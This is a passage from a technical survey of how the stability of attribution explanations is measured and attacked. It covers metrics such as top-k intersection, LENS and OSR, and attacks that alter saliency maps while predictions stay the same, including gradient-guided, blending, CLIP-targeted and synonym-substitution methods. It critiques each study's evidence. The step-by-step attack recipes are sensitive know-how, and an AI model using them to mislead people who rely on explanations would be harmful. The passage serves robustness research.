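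- Spearman's rank correlation replaces each score by its rank and correlates the ranks. If no scores are tied and $r_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks, it equals $1 - 6\sum_i r_i^2/(d(d^2-1))$.
- Kendall's rank correlation looks at pairs of features. If $C$ pairs are in the same order in both maps and $D$ pairs are in opposite orders, it equals $(C - D)/(C + D)$. A value of 0.5 means that 75% of pairs kept their order.
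- Top-$k$ intersection is $|S_k \cap T_k|/k$, where $S_k$ and $T_k$ are the sets of the $k$ highest-scored features in the two maps.

According to Jyoti and colleagues, L2 is widely used as a general distance, Spearman's correlation is popular for judging attacks, and Kendall's correlation and top-$k$ intersection are the usual choices for judging defences.

These measures can give different results for the same change. Doubling every score can produce a large L2 distance but leaves cosine similarity and both rank correlations at 1. L2 distances for two attribution methods are therefore hard to compare when one method produces larger scores. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) rescales each map so that its scores sum to one, but this fails if positive and negative scores cancel out. The rank correlations weight every feature equally, so reshuffling thousands of unimportant background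 pixels can outweigh a change among the most important ones. Top-$k$ intersection ignores the background, but its cut-off is sharp, so when $k$ is 1,000, a tiny change in scores can alter the result by swapping the features ranked 1,000 and 1,001.

Metrics with similar names can have different scales. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* divides the overlap of the two maps' top 20% of pixels by their union, whereas top-$k$ intersection divides it by $k$. Two maps that share half of their top pixels score 0.5 on top-$k$ intersection but 0.33 on this version.

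### Three pixels that move

On images, most of these measures also ignore how far a highlight has moved. For example, a map of 7 by 7 pixels might have a score of 1 at three vertically adjacent pixels in the second column and 0 everywhere else. If a small change to the input moves this highlight one pixel to the right, a viewer would see almost the same map, but the three highest-scoring pixels are all different, so top-3 intersection falls from 1 to 0. It would also fall to 0 if the highlight moved four pixels, to the other side of the map.

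| Measure | Identical maps | Moved one pixel | Moved four pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | 0 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| Cosine similarity | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| SSIM over the whole map, with negligible constants | 1 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Spearman | 1 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Kendall, corrected for ties | 1 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Top-3 intersection | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-3 intersection, allowing one pixel | 1 | 1 | 0 |
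| L2 distance after smoothing | 0 | 0.68 | 1.19 |
| Spearman after smoothing | 1 | 0.53 | −0.42 |

The measures in the first six rows don't distinguish a tiny shift from a large one, although in practice people usually compute SSIM in small windows and average the results, which makes it somewhat sensitive to position. Ties also affect Kendall's correlation. It is −0.07 with the usual correction for ties, but the simple formula above drops tied pairs and gives −1, the worst possible value. LIME's image maps contain many ties because all pixels in a patch share a score.

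The last three rows use a remedy by Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*. They count a top pixel as preserved if the other map has a top pixel nearby. If $N_w(S)$ contains every pixel within $w$ rows and $w$ columns of a pixel in $S$, their two locality-sensitive (LENS) scores are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|S_k \cap N_w(T_k)|}{k}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|T_k \cap N_w(S_k)|}{k}.$$

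Precision is the share of old top pixels that have a new top pixel nearby, and recall is the share of new top pixels that have an old one nearby. In the example with $w = 1$, both are 1 when the pixels move by one and 0 when they move by four. Before computing rank correlations, Kamath and colleagues replace each score with the average over the surrounding square. They prove that this smoothing never increases the L2 distance between two maps, so existing upper bounds on that distance still hold.

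Changing the metric makes attributions look much more robust. Kamath and colleagues attacked integrated gradients with the method of Ghorbani and colleagues. On two datasets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing, the average top-$k$ intersection was about 40%, but precision with $w = 1$ was above 90%. For one flower photograph, the intersection was 0.14, while precision and recall with $w = 2$ were 0.62 and 0.40.

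They also noticed that the top 1,000 pixels often crowd into one small part of an image. Their "diverse" variant picks the highest-scored pixel, excludes its neighbours, and repeats until it has $k$ pixels. For the same flower, this alone raised the intersection only to 0.22, but adding the two-pixel allowance raised recall to 0.95. On ImageNet, with random noise instead of a targeted attack, the results for a normally trained ResNet-50 were:

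| Attribution method | Top-$k$ intersection | Recall, $w = 3$ | Recall, $w = 3$, diverse pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

(DeepLIFT is a relative of LRP that compares activations with those for a baseline.)

This improvement means less if unrelated maps would also score highly. With $w = 3$, each top pixel has a neighbourhood of 49 pixels. If two maps each scattered 1,000 top pixels at random over a 224 by 224 image, recall would be about 0.62 and top-$k$ intersection about 0.02, so 0.71 is not far above chance for scattered maps. The chance level is lower when the top pixels form clusters, and higher for the diverse variant because it spreads them out. A small $w$ avoids most of this problem, so the results with $w = 1$ are more convincing.

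High LENS scores after an attack on top-$k$ intersection also don't rule out a better attack on LENS. Kamath and colleagues tried to attack LENS precision directly, but their attack was weaker than the original one, even when measured by LENS precision. This suggests their optimisation failed, and they say attacks on these measures may need new ideas.

Their survey of human viewers is weak support for LENS. People saw a flower photograph with two maps, one from the original image and one from an altered copy, and 70.37% of responses counted as agreeing with LENS. But three of the four possible answers counted as agreement. People could say that the maps were the same, that they were different but both related to the image, or that they preferred the map from the altered copy. Only a preference for the original image's map counted for top-$k$ intersection. If all four answers were equally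 likely, 75% of responses would have favoured LENS. Adebayo and colleagues noted in 2018 that measuring how people perceive such differences was still an open problem.

The shift to tolerate in an explanation depends on the application. A shift of one pixel is harmless on a large flower but may matter on a tiny lesion. This tolerance doesn't apply to tabular data, because features such as income have no spatial neighbours.

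### Maximum sensitivity and the Lipschitz estimate

Yeh and colleagues define maximum sensitivity as the largest change in the explanation within a radius $r$:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x) = \max_{\|\tilde{x} - x\| \le r} \|g(\tilde{x}) - g(x)\|.$$

The local Lipschitz estimate divides by the distance between the inputs:

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|\tilde{x} - x\| \le r} \frac{\|g(\tilde{x}) - g(x)\|_2}{\|\tilde{x} - x\|_2}.$$

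Lower values are better for both measures. Yeh and colleagues prefer maximum sensitivity, partly because it stays finite where a ReLU network's gradient jumps and no Lipschitz constant exists, and because one can estimate it by sampling random inputs within the radius.

Random trials can only underestimate the maximum, and in an image with thousands of pixels they may miss it by a wide margin. *Meta-evaluating stability measures* (2024) tested the metric on explanations whose stability was known in advance. Perfectly stable explanations correctly scored 0, but very unstable ones scored only 0.011, or 0.010 when the metric averaged the change instead of taking the maximum. A low score on either version is therefore weak evidence of stability unless the tester has also searched for bad cases.

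Neither score has a natural threshold. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* uses the Lipschitz estimate only to compare methods, because what counts as a reasonable value depends on the application.

### Comparing the change with what the model did

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that these scores assume the model behaves alike on similar inputs. They trained a small network to separate two classes of points and found nearby points that it put in the same class but represented very differently inside. They argue that a faithful explanation should change between such points. Their relative input stability is

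$$\mathrm{RIS}(x) = \max_{\tilde{x}} \frac{\left\|\frac{g(x) - g(\tilde{x})}{g(x)}\right\|_p}{\max\left(\left\|\frac{x - \tilde{x}}{x}\right\|_p,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)},$$

where the divisions are feature by feature and $\tilde{x}$ ranges over nearby inputs with the same predicted class. Higher values mean less stability. Relative representation stability replaces the inputs in the denominator with the activations of a hidden layer. Relative output stability uses the absolute change in the logits, which are the class scores before conversion to probabilities.

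Percentage changes make methods with different scales comparable, but they exaggerate changes in tiny scores. A change from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as one from 1 to 2, and the percentage is undefined when the original score is zero.

The floor $\epsilon_{\min}$ can also matter. When the explanation is the gradient of $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$, moving the input from $(2.4, 2.5)$ to $(2.5, 2.4)$ changes each feature of both the input and the explanation by about 4%, so the relative input stability ratio for this pair is 1. The output stays at 6, so relative output stability divides by the floor. Its ratio is about 58 with a floor of 0.001 and 578 with a floor of 0.0001.

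Agarwal and colleagues tested six attribution methods and a random one on three tables of personal data, using 100 test points and 50 altered copies of each. SmoothGrad was the most stable, by 12.7% on average, when they compared changes in the explanation with changes in the model's representation or output. All methods had lower median values on relative input stability than on the other two scores, but each score divides by a different quantity, so this doesn't show that explanations are more stable relative to the input.

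Prediction-saliency correlation (PSC) asks whether maps change when predictions do. Zhang, Chao and colleagues, in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, alter each of $N$ images and compute

$$\mathrm{PSC} = \mathrm{corr}_{i}\big(\mathrm{JS}(p_i, p'_i),\ \mathrm{JS}(m_i, m'_i)\big),$$

where $p_i$ and $m_i$ are the prediction and map for image $i$, the primes mark the altered image, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. A value of 1 is ideal. For chest X-rays, none of seven methods scored above 0.25 on images altered to change the prediction but keep the map, or above 0.12 on images altered to do the reverse.

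These low values are hard to interpret because a correlation needs variation in both quantities. If every alteration leaves the prediction almost unchanged, the correlation mostly reflects noise. If the map never changed at all, the correlation would be undefined, even though an unchanging map is what one would want on those images. PSC makes more sense for a mix of alterations, some of which change the prediction.

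### Requiring similar outputs

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, go further and leave out pairs of inputs that the model treats differently. They argue that a badly trained network may give quite different outputs for two images that look the same, and that the attribution method isn't to blame if the explanations then differ too. In one of their tests, random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel changed the predicted class of about half the copies of an image, and noise of up to 0.06 changed it for 85%.

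If $F_y$ is the logit of the predicted class, an input $\tilde{x}$ counts as similar to $x$ when

$$|F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde{x})| \le \delta \quad \text{and} \quad \|\tilde{x} - x\|_2 \le \rho.$$

Their metric, Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR), is the average L2 distance between the explanation of $x$ and the explanations of such inputs. Lower is better. Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022) had already assumed in *Is your explanation stable?* that explanations should be similar when both the inputs and the outputs are.

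To find similar inputs, Kiourti and colleagues train a generative adversarial network (GAN) for each image. A GAN consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator, which learns to distinguish those images from real ones. Here the "real" images are about 1,500 copies of the image being explained, so the generator learns to make near-copies. Extra terms in the generator's loss are meant to preserve the predicted class and keep the logit within $\delta$. Training takes about 46 seconds for a small CIFAR-10 image and 3 minutes for a chest X-ray.

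The logit term doesn't do what they describe. As printed, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_y = \begin{cases} |F_y(x) - F_y(G(z)) - \delta| & \text{if } F_y(x) - F_y(G(z)) < \delta, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $G(z)$ is the generated image. This penalises images until their logit has fallen by $\delta$ or more, so it pushes them towards the edge of the permitted set or beyond it. The other terms pull in the opposite direction, and Kiourti and colleagues report that the images stayed within $\delta$.

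They deliberately set $\delta$ to a high value, 5, so that the same-class requirement would set the limit. If the other logits don't change, a fall of 5 takes the network's confidence from 99.9% to 87%. The condition is therefore not much stricter than the older rule that both inputs must have the same predicted class.

The main experiment compares a well-trained network with a badly trained one on each of three image collections. The badly trained networks had only one or two passes through the training data, and their accuracy was 57% instead of 84% on CIFAR-10 and 77% instead of 95% on chest X-rays. Kiourti and colleagues reason that a metric that measures only the attribution method should rank the methods in the same order for both networks. OSR did so on all three collections.

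An older sensitivity metric, which compares explanations of nearby images in the dataset, ranked explanation methods differently for well-trained and badly trained networks. On CIFAR-10, it ranked integrated gradients last for the well-trained network but fourth for the badly trained one. On X-rays, guided backpropagation fell from third to last. On handwritten digits, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient swapped the top two places.

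A consistent ranking can still be wrong, since ranking the methods alphabetically would be just as consistent. The experiment also changes two things at once, because OSR limits the logit and uses generated near-copies, while the older metric uses other images from the dataset. The near-copies alone might explain the steadier ranking. Computing both metrics on the same generated images, with and without the limit on the logit, would show what the limit contributes.

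### The method's stability and the model's

Separating the method's instability from the model's helps when choosing an attribution method. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, LIME and SHAP explanations were stable for a linear classifier but varied considerably between nearby points for a neural network trained on the same data. Scoring the methods on the network alone could make both look worse than they are. Yeh and colleagues prove that if an explanation is much more sensitive than the model around some input, its infidelity must be large somewhere nearby, so instability beyond the model's own is a sign of unfaithfulness.

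But a model can produce similar outputs for different reasons. OSR would penalise the gradient method for the change in the product function's gradient between $(2.4, 2.5)$ and $(2.5, 2.4)$, although that change comes from the function itself. A network could also reach the same logit by using the caption in one image and the picture in another. Agarwal and colleagues' comparison of hidden layers might detect this, but it requires access to the network and a choice of layer.

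OSR also does not measure how much the explanation changes for the pairs it leaves out. If a small change to an X-ray greatly lowers the model's confidence, a doctor would want to know whether the map changes too. If the map moves to the wrong lung, it does not matter to the doctor whether the explanation method or the network is at fault. Tests of a system already in use should therefore cover the method and the model together, with every change that the threat model permits.

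How stable an explanation should be also depends on its purpose. Suppose a network relies partly on background noise that differs from image to image. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* suggests that someone debugging the network needs to see this noise in the explanation, even though it makes the explanation unstable. Someone using the network to learn about a disease should want only the evidence that stays relevant across similar inputs, so the explanation may have to be more stable than the model itself.

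### Why a constant explanation wins

An explanation that never changes has a maximum sensitivity and a Lipschitz estimate of 0, the best possible values, and scores perfectly on OSR, top-$k$ intersection and the LENS metrics. Yeh and colleagues point out that any constant explanation is optimal for sensitivity, even if it is nonsense.

Faithfulness metrics can detect an explanation that always gives every feature a score of zero. On the three-feature function from the faithfulness tests, where removing each feature on its own lowers the output by 6, 6 and 1, this explanation has an infidelity of $(36 + 36 + 1)/3 \approx 24.3$, compared with 6 for integrated gradients.

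Real methods can show the same conflict. In Yeh and colleagues' results on ImageNet, the explanation they fitted to the removal of squares had the lowest infidelity, 0.04, but also the highest maximum sensitivity, 1.33. Smoothed guided backpropagation was the most stable method, with a maximum sensitivity of 0.41 and an infidelity of 0.15. Guided backpropagation's results on the randomisation test suggest that this stability may partly reflect how little the method depends on the network.

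Kiourti and colleagues found a similar pattern and asked whether there is a trade-off between stability and faithfulness. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method by OSR but had the lowest faithfulness correlation, while integrated gradients and gradient times input were less stable and more faithful. However, faithfulness correlation suits methods that estimate how much the output falls, as those two do. SmoothGrad averages slopes, so it could score badly even if the slopes were right.

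Yeh and colleagues tested gradients separately, using an infidelity measure suited to them. On handwritten digits, smoothing the gradient reduced its maximum sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. Making an explanation more stable therefore doesn't always reduce its faithfulness, but only measuring faithfulness separately can show whether it has.

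## Testing explanations with small changes to the input

Random sampling can easily miss the change to an input that alters its explanation most. A prediction-preserving attack searches for that change, so it serves as a worst-case test of stability. If the attack finds an image within the perturbation budget that keeps its label but has a very different map, the explanation is unstable around the original image. Failing to find one doesn't prove stability, because a better attack might succeed. The measured change is therefore a lower bound on the worst case, and only a certificate can give an upper bound.

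A successful attack doesn't prove that either map is wrong. Ghorbani and colleagues, who published the first such attack in 2017, point out that both maps may correctly describe a network whose behaviour changes abruptly with its input.

### Searching for the worst change

The attack by Ghorbani and colleagues assumes full access to the network. It scales the absolute scores to sum to one, so that making every score larger or smaller doesn't count as a change. The attacker then picks a quantity $D$ to increase. There are three versions:

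- The top-$k$ attack uses $D(\tilde{x}) = -\sum_{i \in B} g_i(\tilde{x})$, where $B$ is the set of the $k$ features that scored highest on the original image. It drains the score from those features.
- The centre-of-mass attack uses $D(\tilde{x}) = \|C(\tilde{x}) - C(x)\|_2$, where $C$ is the average pixel position, weighted by the scores. It pushes the highlighted area across the image.
- The targeted attack uses $D(\tilde{x}) = \sum_{i \in A} g_i(\tilde{x})$, where $A$ is a region that the attacker wants the map to highlight.

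The search is the same for all three:

1. Start from the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of $D$ with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that increases $D$.
3. If a pixel is now more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, put it back at the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, keeping every image along the way.
5. Discard the images whose predicted class has changed, and return the one with the largest $D$ among the rest.

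Steps 2 and 3 together are

$$x^{(p)} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x^{(p-1)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla D(x^{(p-1)}))\big).$$

Using only the sign of the gradient changes every pixel by the same amount, which makes full use of a per-pixel limit. The predicted class is not considered until step 5, so the search itself does nothing to keep it unchanged.

The product function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ is small enough to attack by hand. At $(2.4, 2.5)$ its gradient is $(2.5, 2.4)$, so $x_1$ ranks first with 0.510 of the total score. A top-1 attack tries to reduce that share, which equals $x_2/(x_1 + x_2)$. Raising $x_1$ and lowering $x_2$ both reduce it, so each step adds $\alpha$ to $x_1$ and subtracts $\alpha$ from $x_2$. With $\alpha = 0.04$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the attack runs as follows:

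| Step | Input | Share of the score on $x_1$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (2.40, 2.50) | 0.510 | 6.0000 |
| 1 | (2.44, 2.46) | 0.502 | 6.0024 |
| 2 | (2.48, 2.42) | 0.494 | 6.0016 |
| 3 | (2.50, 2.40) | 0.490 | 6.0000 |

$x_2$ already ranks first after the second step. The third step would have reached $(2.52, 2.38)$, but clipping pulls both features back to the limit. The output hardly changes because raising one factor and lowering the other nearly cancel out. A model that approves applications above 5.9 would therefore approve all four inputs.

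### Why ReLU networks need a smooth stand-in

In step 2, the attacker computes the gradient of $D$. Since $D$ depends on the map, and the map is often itself a gradient, this often requires second derivatives of the network. In a ReLU network these are zero almost everywhere, because the function consists of linear pieces joined at sharp bends.

In the earlier example $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 0.1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, the gradient score of $x_2$ jumps from 0 to 0.1 as $x_2$ passes zero. An attacker who starts from $x_2 = -0.05$ could raise that score by moving $x_2$ past zero, but a tiny move in either direction leaves it at 0. The gradient of $D$ is therefore zero, so following it doesn't change the input.

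Ghorbani and colleagues solve this by replacing ReLU with softplus while they search. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, do the same, using

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big).$$

This function follows ReLU closely but rounds off the bend, and a larger $\beta$ makes the bend sharper. With $\beta = 10$, the score of $x_2$ at $-0.05$ is about 0.038 and rises at a rate of 0.24 per unit, so the attacker can tell which way to change the input. Both groups then test the finished image on the original ReLU network, since success against the stand-in would not show that the attack works on the original.

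A small $\beta$ lets the attacker detect distant bends, but makes the stand-in's maps less like those of the real network. At $x_2 = -1$, further from the bend, the score still rises by about 0.00005 per unit with $\beta = 10$. With $\beta = 100$ the rate is around $10^{-43}$, which is effectively zero. Dombrowski and colleagues raise $\beta$ from 10 to 100 during the attack, which they say works slightly better than keeping it fixed. For DenseNet-121, they had to go from 30 to 300 because its maps at lower values no longer resembled the ReLU maps.

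The problem is easier to overlook with gradient times input. That map contains the input itself, so the gradient of $D$ isn't zero even with ReLU, and the attack appears to run normally. But that gradient omits changes in the slopes, which are usually what an attacker wants to exploit.

### Aiming for a chosen map

Dombrowski and colleagues try to reproduce an entire map $r$ rather than highlight a region. They minimise

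$$\|g(\tilde{x}) - r\|^2 + \gamma\,\|p(\tilde{x}) - p(x)\|^2,$$

where $p$ is the network's vector of outputs for all the classes and $\gamma$ sets how much weight to give to keeping them constant. After each step of gradient descent, they reset any pixel that has left the valid range of colours.

Any change in the outputs adds to the loss throughout the search, which keeps the prediction much more stable than a check on the label would. But the loss doesn't limit how much the pixels may change. Dombrowski and colleagues want the change to be imperceptible, but they compare the original and altered images afterwards instead of setting a limit in advance, so their results don't show how much manipulation is possible within, say, 8/255 per pixel.

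They attacked 100 random ImageNet photographs on VGG-16, a standard image network, for each of six explanation methods: the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and pattern attribution, a variant of backpropagation that uses learned patterns. In these tests, the target was always the map of another randomly chosen photograph. In one example, a picture of a dog received the map of a cat. In another, they made the map display a sentence saying it had been manipulated.

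No alteration changed a photograph's predicted class, and the median change in the output vector was about 0.001 for every method. The altered maps closely resembled their targets on all three similarity measures. The attack on the gradient worked comparably well on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. Dombrowski and colleagues also manipulated LRP maps on CIFAR-10.

Ghorbani and colleagues used a smaller ImageNet network, SqueezeNet, and 512 photographs that it classified correctly. They took 300 steps of 0.5 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, with budgets of up to about 8. They attacked the gradient, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, the last of which was the hardest to change. They give no average result for the targeted attack because each image needs its own target region, but in one example the attack moved the map's highlighted area from a trailer truck to the cloud above it. Explanations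 were harder to change on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, which fits their view that inputs with more features are easier to attack.

Both experiments used networks from the mid-2010s, and later summaries sometimes overstate the results. Sarpong and Commey list Grad-CAM among the methods the two papers broke, although neither paper reports attacking it. They also write that the change in the map can be made arbitrarily large. That can't be true of the maps in Ghorbani and colleagues' attack, because each map's scores are non-negative and sum to one, so the absolute differences between two maps can add up to at most 2.

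### How much worse than noise?

An attack result is hard to interpret without knowing how much random noise of the same size would change the explanation. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore also moved each pixel up or down by $\epsilon$ at random. At $\epsilon = 8$, fewer than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000, on average, for all three explanation methods. An attack of the same size that displaced 70% of the top pixels would therefore be no more effective than random noise by this measure.

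The top-$k$ and centre-of-mass attacks changed the maps far more than noise did, as measured by both top-1,000 intersection and rank correlation. Noise visibly disturbed small pockets of the map but left the overall shape intact, while the centre-of-mass attack moved the highlight somewhere else. The distance moved by the centre of mass matched these visible changes better than the other measures tried.

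Noise is an even more important comparison for attacks that can't use gradients, because such attacks have less information to guide them. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, propose one that needs only the model's predictions and explanations and takes a single step. It works like this:

1. Find the runner-up class for the original image, meaning the class with the second-highest probability. For a picture of a dog, this might be "cat".
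2. From a collection of images of that class, take one that the model classifies with the highest confidence.
3. Compute its explanation and select a share of the features with positive scores, starting from the highest.
4. At those positions, blend the cat picture into the dog picture, with weight $\alpha$ on the cat and $1 - \alpha$ on the dog.

Pesce and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, ViT-B16. They measured the change in an explanation as the summed absolute difference between the two maps, divided by the summed absolute scores of the original map. The table shows some of their results for DeepLIFT SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT scores over several baselines. Each cell shows the change in the explanation, followed by the average change in the model's confidence in percentage points.

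| Network | $\alpha$ | Share of features | Attack | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.03 | 1% | 11.5%, 0.33 | 15.1%, 0.14 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.03 | 10% | 37.6%, 1.06 | 35.4%, 0.43 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.09 | 5% | 48.4%, 2.66 | 50.4%, 1.04 |
| ViT-B16 | 0.03 | 1% | 25.9%, 0.34 | 11.0%, 0.06 |
| ViT-B16 | 0.03 | 10% | 71.9%, 1.08 | 31.5%, 0.18 |
| ViT-B16 | 0.09 | 20% | 149.0%, 5.14 | 85.6%, 1.08 |

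At the same settings, the attack on the transformer changed the explanation about twice as much as noise did. On ResNet-18, the attack had only slightly more effect than noise, and with 1% or 5% of the features it had less effect than noise at every value of $\alpha$. These small shares matter most to an attacker because they are the hardest to notice.

The comparison looks different when the attack and the noise are matched by their effect on the prediction instead of by their settings. On the transformer, the attack and a stronger level of noise both moved the confidence by 1.08 points, but the attack changed the explanation by 71.9% and the noise changed it by 85.6%. On ResNet-18, where both moved the confidence by about one point, the attack changed the explanation by 37.6% and the noise by 50.4%. This suggests that blending in another class has no special advantage in changing the explanation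 while leaving the prediction largely intact. Noise isn't necessarily the better attack, though, because stronger noise may be easier to see.

Without the rescaling that Ghorbani and colleagues use, a reader also can't tell how much of a 149% change comes from highlights that moved and how much from larger scores. Doubling every score in a map counts as a 100% change, though the map would look identical on a screen. Two maps with equal totals and no overlap differ by 200%.

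### Vision-language models

The model CLIP places images and texts in a shared space and can label an image by finding the closest text. One common explanation divides the image into patches and scores each by its similarity to a text such as "bench". In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) attack these explanations with X-Shift, which alters the image to move its patches closer to a text the attacker has chosen, such as "ground". Extra terms in the loss preserve the label "bench".

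Every step of the attack computes a gradient through the network, which in practice requires the weights, although Babadi and Karimipour describe the attack as needing no access to the model's parameters. Assuming access to the weights is realistic for CLIP, whose weights are public, but not for a model behind a commercial interface.

The overlap between the top-scoring patches before and after the attack is the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either. Across three versions of CLIP, it was 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet and, on two collections of captioned photographs, 0.56 to 0.61 (MS-COCO) and 0.73 to 0.87 (Flickr30k). The top-$k$ intersection, which is the share of top patches that stayed in the top $k$, was roughly 62% to 71% on ImageNet and 84% to 93% on Flickr30k. These changes are moderate, and the example images, in which the highlight jumps from a bench to the background,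 make the effect look larger than it is on average.

Babadi and Karimipour also tried images made for one version of CLIP on the others. Lower values mean that the map changed more.

| Attack made on | Tested on ViT-L/14 | Tested on ViT-B/16 | Tested on ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Images made on ViT-B/32 worked almost as well on ViT-B/16 as on ViT-B/32, whereas images made on ViT-L/14 transferred poorly. An attacker without the target model's weights could therefore sometimes use a related public model. The evidence for transfer to other explanation methods is weaker. It consists of example maps from RISE, ScoreCAM and a gradient-based method. According to Babadi and Karimipour, these methods produce diffuse maps for CLIP even on unaltered images.

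One of their results makes it hard to say why the maps change. They removed the main term that redirects the map and expected the attack to fail. Lower overlap means more change, and the overlap was 0.72 without that term and 0.79 with the full attack, so the map changed more without it. They describe this as minimal drift, which reads the measure backwards. A comparison with random noise of the same size would be useful.

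CLIP's similarity maps may also be unusually easy for an attacker to change separately from its predictions, because the label comes from a summary vector for the whole image, while the map comes from the vectors of the individual patches. A gradient map is harder to separate from the prediction because it is a derivative of the output itself. If CLIP's maps and predictions do separate this easily, the attack has exposed a problem of faithfulness as well as stability.

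### Replacing words with synonyms

An attacker can't change a word by a small amount, so attacks on text replace whole words, and the budget limits how many words they can replace. Readers can see the replacements, so the attacker tries to preserve the text's meaning.

Ivankay and colleagues developed such an attack in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (2022). As Jyoti and colleagues describe it, the attack first blanks out each word in turn and ranks the words by how much this changes the attribution. It then looks up synonyms for a word, using word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms close together, and picks the one that changes the attribution most. To help preserve the meaning, the attack may replace only a limited number of words, and each replacement must be the same part of speech as the original. Ivankay and colleagues applied the attack to gradient maps, integrated gradients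 and attention weights, on news articles and several sets of reviews.

*Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (Sinha et al., 2021) uses a similar search to attack integrated gradients and LIME. The search goes through the words in order of importance and replaces each with whichever of its closest neighbours most increases the distance between the explanations of the original and changed sentences. One of the distances used adapts the centre-of-mass attack to text and tracks where in the sentence the score is concentrated. The search works on LIME, which has no gradient to follow, because it only needs to run LIME on each candidate sentence and compare the results.

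The weak point of these tests is the requirement that changes preserve the input's meaning. Word lists treat the adjectives "cheap" and "inexpensive" as synonyms, but a review that calls a film's effects cheap is harsher than one that calls them inexpensive. If a classifier gives more weight to "cheap", its explanation should change. This problem is much less common with pixel changes of 8/255. A fair test on text therefore needs people to confirm that the meaning is unchanged, and a comparison with randomly chosen synonym substitutions in the same number of places. For LIME, it also needs repeated runs on the unaltered text, because LIME's sampling alone changes the scores.

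There is much less evidence about attributions for large language models. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods on six such models and three tasks. Its own method adds noise of limited size to the input words' vectors and scores each word by how robust the model is to the noise. The comparison tested whether the scores were faithful, and whether a second model could recover the answer from the top-scored words alone. It did not test how far an attacker could change the scores without changing the answer. Such a test would first have to define when two answers count as the same, since a language model can word the same answer in many ways.

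### Tables of security data

Security analysts use SHAP to decide which alerts deserve attention. In *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) trained small neural networks to recognise phishing addresses and malicious network traffic. They then attacked the inputs, changing each feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations, and measured the average change in each feature's SHAP score on 256 test records. The scores changed more when the attack could make larger changes to the inputs, and most of the change in scores was in a few features, such as those describing redirects and links in a web page.

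However, these attacks are designed to cause wrong predictions, and they succeed. The fast gradient sign method cut the phishing network's accuracy from about 0.91 to 0.30. SHAP scores sum to the model's output, apart from a constant, so a large change in the output must also change the scores. Rajhans and Khawarey conclude that failures of accuracy and of explanation occur together, but part of that connection follows from how SHAP scores are calculated. Measuring the change in scores only on records whose output did not change would show how unstable the explanations were apart from this effect.

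Their follow-up, *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), comes closer to that. It adds two kinds of model built from many decision trees, random forests and XGBoost, and introduces an Explainability Stability Index:

$$\mathrm{ESI} = 1 - \frac{1}{\epsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\epsilon_{\max}} \frac{\bar{D}(\epsilon)}{\bar{D}(\epsilon_{\max})}\,d\epsilon,$$

where $\bar{D}(\epsilon)$ is the average change in the SHAP scores at budget $\epsilon$. One of the attacks, ZOO, left XGBoost's accuracy on phishing addresses almost untouched, at an average of 0.980 over all budgets compared with 0.981 before the attack. Even so, XGBoost's index under ZOO was only 0.06 to 0.16, while random forests reached 0.14 to 0.29. Rajhans and Khawarey take this as evidence that predictions can be robust while explanations drift substantially.

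The index can't show that the scores changed "substantially", because it divides by the largest change observed. If the change grows in proportion to the budget, the index is 0.5, whether the scores change by a millionth or by their whole value. A low index means that most of the change appeared at small budgets. Rajhans and Khawarey acknowledge that the index measures the shape of the curve rather than its height, so readers also need the raw changes.

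Tabular data also needs something like the meaning constraint on text. The phishing data in the follow-up has 48 features that take only two or three values, and the traffic data codes the network protocol as a whole number. Changing such a feature by a fraction of a standard deviation produces a record of an address or a connection that can't exist. Rajhans and Khawarey defend their budget as an upper bound on what an attacker could do. A stability test would be more informative if it allowed only records that an attacker could produce, and let the features that can change jump from one value to another.

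### How an attack test can mislead

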